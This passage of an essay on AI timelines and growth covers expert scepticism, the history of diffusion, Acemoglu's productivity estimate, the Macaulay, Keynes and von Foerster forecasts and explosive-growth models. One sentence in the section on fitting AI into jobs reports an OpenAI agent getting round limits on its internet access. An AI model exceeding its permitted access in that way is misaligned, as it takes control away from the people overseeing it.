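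Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He would combine them with programs that follow explicit rules. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI.

The two-minute horizon that METR gave an AI system for making coffee is about what LeCun would expect. But the companies have changed their methods since he and Marcus first made these arguments. Their reasoning models also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they can run programs and search the web while they work. Even if LeCun is right that predicting text isn't enough, he could be wrong about the products now on sale, which do more than predict text.

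Neither man thinks that human-level AI is impossible. If they are right, it will come later and by a different route, and much of the money in the AI boom is going into the wrong method. A crash that ended the largest training runs might then delay AGI very little, and it might even free some researchers to work on something better. (LeCun has an interest in this too, since he left Meta to found a company that works on the alternative.)

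### AI as normal technology

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like in each year up to 2026. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University disagree with him about nearly everything concerning AI's effects, but in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call his 2021 predictions about the technology eerily accurate. Kokotajlo has admitted that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

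Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why the effects of AI might lag so far behind its abilities. In an essay of 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate four things that people often run together:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns a method into a product that people can use, such as a code editor with a language model inside it.
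- Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use the product.
- Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require firms, laws and social norms to change.

Each stage of AI's development and adoption moves at its own speed, and Narayanan lists what slows it down. Researchers tend to concentrate on the same few ideas. A model that gets a task right most of the time may still be too unreliable to sell. Users need time to learn what a product is good for, and organisations and legislatures move even more slowly. He thinks AI's transformative effects will take decades to unfold.

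Caution about safety causes much of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor have studied attempts to use AI to predict sepsis in hospital patients, and Prospect reports that such systems often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because so many odd things happen on roads. Caution slows invention too, because a system that has to learn from real driving can learn only as fast as people let it drive. Doctors are similarly careful. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter cites a survey in which most American doctors used AI, but many used it for chores such as transcribing dictation. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

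They also think that many claims of rapid adoption confuse having access to a tool with using it. OpenAI could release a reasoning model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, yet almost a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using one on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides from about the same time, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5–3.5% of their working hours. He estimates that this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to saving a quarter of the time in those hours.

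These figures date from 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for this, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, they told readers not to treat the disappointment as support for their view, and said that a breakthrough the next day wouldn't have counted against it. By the same reasoning, a stock market crash would be very weak evidence about how long AI will take to spread. They compare AI to electricity and don't expect it to go away or shrink to a niche.

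This makes their view hard to test. They decline to say what the world will look like in 2035 because, they say, people's choices will decide it, and they describe the view as a prescription as much as a prediction. But they did predict that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were better than debating champions at changing people's minds, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that giving money away isn't always against a person's interests, but that objection has limited force.

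Their case against superintelligence is more radical than their case for slow diffusion. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on how it is defined. People already use computers, books and one another to think, so they think AI should be compared with a team of people who have AI tools. They also think few tasks reward raw computation the way chess does. Progress in medicine, for instance, is limited largely by gaps in human knowledge. They doubt that AI systems could become superintelligent by improving their own design, because many of the obstacles lie outside the system. In a footnote, though, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI does learn to improve itself.

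Several critics accept much of this and still dislike the word "normal". *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting systems much like AGI within a few decades. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, and the piece asks what they will do when machines can do that as well. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that slow timelines "ain't what they used to be". If an economic transformation comes within decades, most people now at school will live through it.

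### How factories adopted electricity

The usual historical evidence for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David. David (1990) tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and found a similar delay in the history of electric power. He remarked that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes, and 8% of homes in towns, had electric light. At about that time, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please!.

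The reason was the design of the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. Even if only one machine needed power, the whole system had to turn, and a breakdown in the shaft could stop every machine.

When factory owners first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the old shafts. In this arrangement, called group drive, each motor drove a group of machines, and the building stayed much as it was. The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then do without the shafts, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and place the machines in the order the work passed through them.

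Factory owners had little reason to scrap a steam engine in good order, and engineers had to learn how to design the new kind of factory. Unit drive became the standard only in the 1920s, roughly forty years after the first power stations. Buteau reports in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* that David found growth in manufacturing productivity sped up by about five percentage points between 1919 and 1929, and that the increase went along with the installation of the small motors used in unit drive.

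Steam was also slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam did little for British productivity until after 1830, according to the IMF (2025). At first, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity much.

Two technologies aren't many to generalise from, and both needed new machinery in every building that used them, whereas AI reaches its users through computers and networks they already have. Still, David's history shows that a delay of decades isn't evidence that a technology is a fraud. Anyone who concluded from the productivity figures in 1900 that electricity was hype would have been wrong.

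### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how much AI might raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. The 2024 draft of his paper gave an upper estimate of 0.71% in total over ten years, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reports. This is about 0.07% a year.

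Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is about equal to those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the fall in their cost. A 10% saving on tasks that make up 5% of the economy is therefore worth 0.5%. Acemoglu multiplies four numbers:

gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of total cost

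= 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

The first number is the estimated share of tasks in the American economy that AI could help with, about a fifth. The second is the estimated share of those tasks that will be worth automating within ten years, which is only 23%, a figure he took from a study of computer vision. Multiplied together, they limit AI's effect to 4.6% of all tasks. The 27% saving is an average from experiments in which people used AI for writing and customer service. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the work concerned, so a 27% saving on labour lowers the total cost by about 15%.

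The assumed saving looks reasonable for AI that assists people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which productivity gains were usually 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments. Acemoglu thinks 27% is too high in general, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) gives his published range as 0.53–0.66%, which is lower than the draft's.

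The share of tasks that AI affects could change the result of this calculation most. It could grow from 4.6% to 100%, a factor of nearly 22. The labour saving can't exceed 100%, so it could grow by a factor of less than four. The table shows how the result changes with these two assumptions when labour's share of cost stays at 57%.

| Assumption | Tasks AI could affect | Share worth automating | Labour cost saved | Fall in total cost |
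|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's draft | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Every affected task is worth automating | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| AI helps with most tasks | 80% | 100% | 27% | 12% |
| AI does most tasks at almost no cost | 80% | 100% | 100% | 46% |

Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, so the estimate in the last row is very rough. If costs did fall by 46%, the same resources would produce about 84% more, which over ten years is an extra 6% a year. That would be a huge change, but far below the 20–30% annual growth some people expect. Those people assume machines would also build more machines and speed up research, and Acemoglu's formula includes neither effect.

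*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses different numbers in the same framework. In its experiments, consultants, analysts and managers were 81% more productive with AI. Its calculation extends the trend to a 175% improvement by the middle of the decade and leaves out Acemoglu's limit on which tasks are worth automating. The result is a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years (0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57).

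This is too high even on its own assumptions. A worker who is 175% more productive takes 36% of the time she used to, so the labour cost falls by 64%. Putting that saving into the formula gives about 7%, which is still ten times Acemoglu's figure. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* lists his estimate beside one by Filippucci and Schief, who expect an extra 0.25–0.6 percentage points of growth a year, or 2.5–6% over the decade.

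The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI will be like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, and then the gains stopped. The dynamo made new kinds of factory possible, and the microscope helped people make further discoveries. If AI proves to be like the microscope, Acemoglu's formula leaves out the most important effect.

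*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work in which Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks AI can't do may limit the gains from automating the rest. If AI instantly does the steps that took half of a process's time, and people still need as long as before for the other steps, output per hour only doubles, however capable the AI is.

Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a useful rough guide to what to expect if AI makes a small share of tasks about a quarter cheaper, a result that would disappoint a lot of investors. It can't show that AI will remain that limited, though people often use it to settle that broader question, because the limit is one of his assumptions.

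### AI that fits into an existing job

Someone who expects fast automation can reply that an AI worker may need much less reorganisation than an electric motor did. Firms already know how to give a new employee an account, a manager and a list of tasks. If an AI system could use the same email, documents and software as a remote worker, it could take over that person's job while colleagues carried on as before. The firm wouldn't have to rebuild anything, and it could hire someone again if the trial went badly.

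Factory owners also kept their old steam engines because they had already paid for them. A salary, by contrast, is an ongoing expense, so a firm that found a cheaper and equally good substitute for an employee would have a reason to switch that month. A new company could start with AI workers and have no old arrangements to change.

This is a good reply, but it assumes an AI that can do the whole job, which the models in Epoch AI's trial couldn't. An AI that reliably does two-thirds of a job is harder to fit into a firm than one that does all of it, because somebody has to divide up the work, check the results and do the rest. So the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe matters most while AI can do only part of a job, and less if it becomes able to do the whole job.

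Even then, some jobs would take much longer to automate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Radiology is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks. A hospital needs someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all affect who that can be. Employers in other fields may also hesitate to trust AI agents with company passwords, after one of OpenAI's agents got round the limits on its internet access in September 2026.

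Automation could therefore be quick in work that people do on a computer, where mistakes do little harm and nobody needs a licence, and very slow elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the enormous cost of not replacing it is now obvious.

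## Growth forecasts that sounded absurd and came true

At almost any date in the last three centuries, people would have found an accurate forecast of the next century's wealth as hard to believe as the economic growth of 20–30% a year that some people now expect from AI. Many reject that growth forecast only because it sounds absurd, while Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable sounds sensible to most people. Given this history, sounding absurd is perhaps only weak evidence against a forecast.

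The Economist printed a version of this argument in a July 2025 issue on the economics of superintelligence, attributing it to Silicon Valley's enthusiasts without endorsing it. As the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger quotes it, the magazine wrote that such growth "may sound preposterous", but that for most of history so did the idea that the economy would grow at all.

Two much older texts are better evidence because enough time has passed to check them. In 1830, Thomas Babington Macaulay predicted what Britain would be like in 1930, and in 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted what rich countries would be like in 2030. Both wrote during slumps and treated them as separate from the long-term trend.

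### Macaulay on the year 1930

Macaulay, the future historian, was reviewing a book by the Poet Laureate, Robert Southey, in the *Edinburgh Review*. Southey thought that ordinary English people had been happier in the early sixteenth century than in the age of factories, and he feared for the country's future. Macaulay replied that the English now had better food, clothes and medicine, and lived longer. He also pointed out that one of Southey's predictions had already failed. Southey had written that Catholics couldn't possibly enter Parliament until the most extreme Whigs came to power, but a Tory government let them in while his book was at the printer's.

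Macaulay admitted that 1830 was a time of "great distress". "A single breaker may recede", he wrote, "but the tide is evidently coming in." He thought the country had been growing richer almost constantly since 1790, despite an enormous war, heavy taxes and a huge public debt.

Macaulay then imagined someone telling the Parliament that met after the crash of 1720, when shares in the South Sea Company collapsed, what England would be like in 1830. London would be twice as populous, the death rate would have halved, coaches would run from London to York in twenty-four hours, and people would sail without wind and begin to ride without horses. The government's yearly revenue would equal the whole debt that frightened them. Macaulay thought the members would have believed this about as readily as they believed *Gulliver's Travels*, though all of it came true. In the full review, which Econlib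 reproduces, he made similar predictions for 1930 and expected many readers to think him insane.

The table compares that picture with what happened. The population figures come from the 1926 and 1931 censuses, and the figures for output per head come from the Maddison Project, a collection of estimates by economic historians.

| Macaulay's picture of 1930 | Britain around 1930 |
|---|---|
| Fifty million people in "these islands" | About 49 million in Britain and Ireland together, and 45 million in Great Britain alone |
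| People better fed, clothed and housed than in 1830 | Right: output per head was about three times as high |
| Sussex and Huntingdonshire richer than the richest parts of Yorkshire's West Riding in 1830 | Very probably right, given that rise in the average |
| Rich farmland up to the tops of Ben Nevis and Helvellyn | Wrong: Britain imported much of its food instead |
| Machines built on undiscovered principles in every house | Partly right: about a third of homes had electricity |
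| No highways but railways, and no travel except by steam | Wrong: Britons owned about a million private cars |
| The debt of 1830 so small that the country could pay it off in a year or two | Right about that debt, but the government now owed about nine times as much, mostly because of the First World War |

This is an impressive record for forecasts made a hundred years ahead, though Macaulay was partly lucky with the population figure. Great Britain's population nearly tripled, from about 16 million, while Ireland's fell from nearly 8 million to just over 4 million because of the famine of the 1840s and the emigration that followed. Macaulay gave no sign of expecting either change, but together they produced almost exactly the total he predicted.

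Macaulay's worst errors were about specific machines. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester was due to open later in 1830, and he assumed that steam would replace every other way of travelling. He did better when he predicted machines based on principles not yet discovered. Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, the principle behind electric generators, in 1831. Macaulay was right that Britain would become far richer but mostly wrong about how, so someone today could be right about how rich the world will be in 2126 and still be wrong that language models will produce that wealth.

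Macaulay denied making a forecast, writing "We prophesy nothing" between his account of 1930 and his account of 1720. He also had a political purpose. He ended the review by urging the government to keep out of the way of progress, and FEE, an American free-market foundation, counts it as his most vigorous defence of laissez-faire.

He also argued more generally that pessimists had a terrible record. In 1640 people said that taxes of a million pounds a year would ruin them. By 1783 statesmen were saying the same about a debt of £240 million, but the country had since become rich enough to carry far more. Every generation could see that life had improved, yet hardly anyone expected it to keep improving. The economics blog Conversable Economist still endorses this argument and questions the basis for confident pessimism after several centuries of improvement.

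However, Macaulay's forecast was for Britain, which had an unusually good century after 1830. Ireland had the same government, and about a million people died there in the famine that began in 1845. Macaulay said he knew of no country that had become less prosperous over fifty years of peace and "tolerably good government", but anyone can defend that rule against a counterexample by deciding afterwards that the country's government wasn't tolerably good.

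### Keynes on the year 2030

The economist John Maynard Keynes first gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as a talk in 1928, before the Wall Street crash. He still published it in October 1930, as the Great Depression was taking hold. He said that the world was suffering from "growing-pains" rather than "the rheumatics of old age".

He also estimated that waste and confusion in the slump were costing Britain at most 7.5% of its national income. By his reckoning, what remained was as much as the whole income would have been five or six years earlier.

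He then predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high. This sounds wildly optimistic for 1930, but the yearly growth it requires is small:

yearly growth = (multiple)^(1/100) − 1

A fourfold increase over a century requires growth of 1.4% a year, and an eightfold increase requires 2.1%. Few people would have called either rate absurd. The forecast sounds strange only because most of us have no feel for how much small annual gains compound over that long.

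Keynes gave the example of Queen Elizabeth I, who put about £40,000 of the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain into overseas trade. He calculated that this money, growing at 3.25% a year from 1580, would have become about £4 billion by 1930, roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments. The correct figure is nearer £2.9 billion. Reaching £4 billion would require a rate of 3.34%, so an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point changes the result by over a billion pounds. Long forecasts are very sensitive to the growth rate, which matters a great deal when people disagree about the rate by a factor of ten.

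Social Democracy 21st Century (2014), another economics blog, compares Keynes's forecast with British output per head in 1990 "international dollars", which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. In the Maddison Project's estimates, output per head rose between 1930 and 2008 from about $5,400 to about $23,700 in Britain, or 4.4 times, and from about $6,200 to about $31,200 in the United States, or five times. Both countries had therefore reached Keynes's range more than twenty years before 2030. The United States is now closer to six times, while Britain has barely grown since the 2008 financial crisis, and neither looks likely to reach eight times by 2030.

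Keynes's growth forecast came true even though its conditions were not met. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but the Second World War began nine years after he made it, and the world's population has since risen from about 2 billion to 8.3 billion.

The Depression was also much worse than Keynes expected, at least in the United States, where output per head fell by nearly a third and took about a decade to recover. A lost decade makes little difference to growth over a century, so his forecast still came true, but a delay of that length would make a forecast of AGI by 2030 wrong. His success therefore supports the claim that AI will arrive eventually much more than the claim that it will arrive on schedule.

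Keynes's shorter-term forecast came true decades late. He thought that within "quite a few years", and in his own lifetime, people might be able to do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the effort. Britain was nowhere near that when he died in 1946, but the richest countries have since passed that mark.

Keynes's best-known error is the fifteen-hour week. Wladawsky-Berger reports it as a prediction that most people would work fifteen hours a week by 2030, which slightly overstates what Keynes wrote. Keynes said that people would still want some work to be content, and that sharing it out in three-hour shifts might keep them occupied for a long time. Even so, he expected far more leisure than people got. Full-time employees in Britain worked about 47 hours a week in 1930 and work about 37 now.

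Incomes have grown enough to allow the 15-hour week that Keynes predicted. Output per head is 4.4 times its 1930 level, so someone who works 37 hours a week now could match the average income of 1930 in about eight and a half hours, and earn nearly twice that in 15. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the longer week on the distribution of the gains, most of which it says went to the well-off after working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Keynes himself noticed another possible reason. He thought that people's absolute needs have a limit, but that their desire to be better off than their neighbours may not.

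Both explanations are probably partly right. Keynes's forecast of what the economy could produce was much more accurate than his forecast of how people would respond. Anyone who forecasts the end of paid work has to predict both.

### The forecasts nobody reprints

A newspaper reprinted Macaulay's passage in December 1930 (DigitalNC, 1930), which its editors probably would not have done if Britain had become poorer. People remember Macaulay and Keynes because they were right, so a list of forecasts made from memory will leave out most of those that sounded absurd and turned out to be wrong.

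One such failure had its day of reckoning in 2026. In 1960, the journal *Science* published an article by three members of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, which gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when the human population would approach infinity. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and work together. A larger population might therefore cope better with its environment and grow faster, so the growth rate would itself rise with the number of people. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got:

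*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The formula divides by zero in mid-November 2026. Because the exponent is almost 1, the predicted population doubles each time the number of years left until then halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after that about 17. The formula's typical error over two thousand years of data was only about 7%.

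Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula was nevertheless more accurate than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The formula stayed close to the actual population until about 1993.

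The formula then failed completely, as population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Open Philanthropy. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, but the actual figure was around 8.3 billion. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on the predicted date, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

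The critics were correct that an infinite population is impossible, and the only open question was when the formula would stop working. Yet someone in 1985 could have defended it much as people now defend explosive growth, by pointing out that it had sounded absurd and experts had laughed at it, but population figures had kept matching it.

Von Foerster probably didn't believe in his doomsday, which he dated to his own birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says it was tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's view, its larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts. Von Foerster and his coauthors said only what would happen if growth continued as before, and they urged people to halve the birth rate. The forecast failed, but the birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half,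 roughly as they wanted.

Birchenall thinks they mistakenly treated the conditions of their own time as permanent. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the population trend since the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

More cautious extrapolations have failed too. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading textbook of its day, suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984. By the 1980 edition, the earliest date was 2002. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without coming close. Samuelson, like many economists, had wrongly assumed that it would keep growing faster than the United States, but he hadn't assumed an unprecedented growth rate.

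Professional futurists have also done poorly. An admirer of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has forecast rapid technological change since the 1980s, credited him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. On a strict reading of the list behind that claim, the figure is about 7%. The two figures differ so much partly because many of the predictions are vague enough for a friendly judge to count as correct.

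One of Kurzweil's clearer predictions was wrong because he overestimated how fast life expectancy was rising and assumed the gains would accelerate. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would be adding more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining years would increase as they got older. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year, and it didn't speed up.

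Other well-known futurists score about as badly by the same strict standard. The physicist Michio Kaku scores 3% and Patrick Dixon scores 10%. Many of them applied one big idea, often exponential progress, to every subject and seldom examined their mistakes. People who knew one field very well tended to do better. In the 1990s, for example, Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft had a good sense of which computing technologies would matter, though they were vague about dates.

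### Why the misses matter

We learn little from a long list of absurd-sounding forecasts that came true unless we also know how many such forecasts failed. Suppose people made 1,000 long-range forecasts, of which 100 came true, and 40 of those 100 had sounded absurd. Those 40 cases would fill a persuasive book, but what we can learn from them depends on how many of the 900 failures had also sounded absurd. The table gives two possibilities.

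| | If 360 failures sounded absurd | If 720 failures sounded absurd |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd-sounding forecasts that came true | 40 | 40 |
| All absurd-sounding forecasts | 400 | 760 |
| Share of absurd-sounding forecasts that came true | 10% | 5% |
| Share of the other forecasts that came true | 10% | 25% |

In the first case, how absurd a forecast sounds is no evidence of whether it will come true. In the second, an absurd-sounding forecast is only a fifth as likely to come true as a sensible one. A persuasive book about absurd-sounding forecasts that came true would be identical in both cases. Nobody knows the real numbers, because nobody has kept a complete record of the forecasts that people laughed at and forgot.

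My guess would be useless here, and so would anyone else's, but the example does show that we can't rule out explosive growth just because it sounds ridiculous. Even in the second case, one absurd-sounding forecast in twenty comes true.

It also helps to ask why a forecast sounds absurd. Keynes's sounded absurd because people underestimate compound growth, an error they could have corrected with a simple calculation. But people were right to find von Foerster's absurd, because it required an infinite number of people on a finite planet.

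### Old growth rates and new ones

Explosive growth would require a rate that no leading economy has ever had, unlike the growth Macaulay and Keynes expected. Macaulay thought a country that had been getting richer would continue to do so, and British output per head then grew by about 1.1% a year until 1930. Keynes expected somewhat faster growth than before, and the British rate from 1930 was about 1.6%. Growth of 30% a year would be roughly ten times the world's recent rate of 3%.

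The table compares how long it takes, at various rates, to become eight times as rich, which was the top of Keynes's range.

| Yearly growth | Example | Time to grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | World output before 1700 | About 2,100 years |
| 1.1% | British output per head, 1830–1930 | About 190 years |
| 2.1% | Keynes's higher figure | 100 years |
| 7.2% | Eight times richer in one generation | 30 years |
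| 30% | Explosive growth | 8 years |

Some economies have grown by about 7% a year for long periods. The Straits Times' *If AI lifts off will living standards follow* gives China, Japan and South Korea as examples. But they were catching up with richer countries, whose machines and methods they could adopt. The richest countries have no richer country to copy, so growth that fast would be new for them, and 30% growth over such a long period would be new for any country.

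One can therefore accept Macaulay's argument and still doubt the AI forecasts. Conversable Economist does both. Its *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) argues, much as Jones and Tonetti do, that even if AI made all software free, the things it couldn't do would still limit how fast the economy could grow.

People who expect explosive growth rightly reply that growth rates have changed before. Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI thats not so bullish* quotes The Economist's figure that world output grew by about 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700. Someone in 1700 who extended that rate, as Macaulay later extended the rate of his own day, would have failed to predict the industrial revolution. So the method that worked well for Macaulay and Keynes can also produce forecasts that are too low.

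This is a better argument for explosive growth than anything in Macaulay or Keynes, because it concerns a change in the growth rate itself. But that change took far longer than the decade or two that many AI forecasters allow. Von Foerster's formula also had an accelerating growth rate, and it failed when richer people chose to have fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI might restart the old acceleration by turning money into researchers. If it can, the forecast deserves to be taken seriously however absurd it sounds, but the case for it has to rest on how AI would speed up growth, not on Macaulay's success in 1830.

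## Whether past growth supports a tenfold acceleration

The world economy grows perhaps a hundred times faster now than it did soon after the invention of farming. Economists who take explosive growth seriously think they know what caused this acceleration and why it stopped around 1880, and they argue that AI workers could restart it.

### The long record

World output grew by only about 0.1% a year in the centuries before 1700, and by almost 3% a year in the twentieth century. Doubling times make such rates easier to compare:

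doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. At 0.1% a year, output takes about 690 years to double.

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) gives the dates when world growth first passed three rates. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy.

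| Yearly growth | When the world first passed it | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | 1400 | 230 years |
| 3% | Shortly after 1900 | 23 years |
| 30% | Not yet | 2.6 years |

Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Someone who extended this pattern in 1905 would have expected the next tenfold rise to take about 40 years, so growth should have reached 30% by the end of the Second World War. It has stayed around 3% instead.

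The early figures are also very uncertain. David Roodman, Davidson's colleague, starts the series in 10,000 BCE with a world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. He gets this by multiplying a guess of four million people by $400 each, an estimate of what a person needs to survive. Most people lived close to that level until about 1800, so estimates of early output are mostly estimates of population. Open Philanthropy quotes two historians, whose population figures are widely used, as writing that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". Ancient Rome and China held censuses, but historians have much less evidence for other places.

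Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500, in which case the table's first two rows mean little. But even with much better data, growth before 1700 would look tiny compared with growth since 1900.

### Why more people once meant faster growth

Output depends on capital (such as machines and buildings), labour, and ideas about how to use them. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but any number of them can use the same method of ploughing, so one good idea can raise everybody's output.

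For most of history, according to Davidson and the economists he follows, ideas and people increased together:

1. Somebody has a useful idea, such as a better way to farm.
2. Farmers grow more food.
3. More food keeps more people alive.
4. More people have more ideas, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Open Philanthropy gives an example in which every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small population might take 3,000 years to have its first 100 ideas. The larger population that results needs only 1,000 years for the next 100, and the one after that needs 300.

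This feedback loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous. Output per head in the leading countries has grown by about 2% a year since, with no sign of speeding up, although the number of researchers has risen enormously. The usual explanation is that ideas have become harder to find, so it takes more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

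AI could restore the loop because people can build AI workers, unlike human ones. Davidson asks us to imagine giving a billion excellent laptops to the people who would benefit most. Output would rise, and another billion would raise it a bit more, but after ten billion hardly anyone would still need one. If each laptop instead came with an AI that could do any work a person could do on it, the supply of users would never run out. A richer economy could then buy more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and make it richer still.

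This works only if AI can replace people in nearly all the work of finding and using new ideas, including running factories and starting companies. An AI that only makes engineers faster doesn't restore the loop, because each copy of it still needs an engineer.

The economist Michael Kremer found some independent evidence for this account of the past. He ranked five regions that had developed in isolation, from largest to smallest population in 10,000 BCE and from most to least advanced technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched exactly. The chance of that happening if the rankings were unrelated is one in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to farm, which might explain the result equally well.

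Most papers on long-run growth instead attribute the acceleration to a one-time change around the time of the industrial revolution. In one version, growth jumped when technology became good enough for firms to switch to methods that needed little land, which had been the main constraint. If that is what happened, history gives us less reason to expect that AI would speed up growth again.

### An equation that reaches infinity

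The feedback loop can be reduced to a single equation, in which the growth rate rises with output:

growth rate = *a* × *Y*^*b*

*Y* is world output, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is zero, the growth rate never changes, so output doubles at regular intervals. If *b* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes 20 years. The economy is then twice as large and grows twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 10 years, the third takes 5, and so on. The times for an endless series of doublings add up to only 40 years, so output becomes infinite by year 40.

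Roodman shows how ordinary investment can produce this result. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to raise each input to two units. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units, to six, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. After one more generation, output would be 1,764.

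The growth model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, which economics students learn, avoids this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society spends on research. Steady growth is therefore an assumption of the model, though it has been accurate for the past century.

Roodman fitted his own version of the equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He ran it forward 10,000 times. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10^69.

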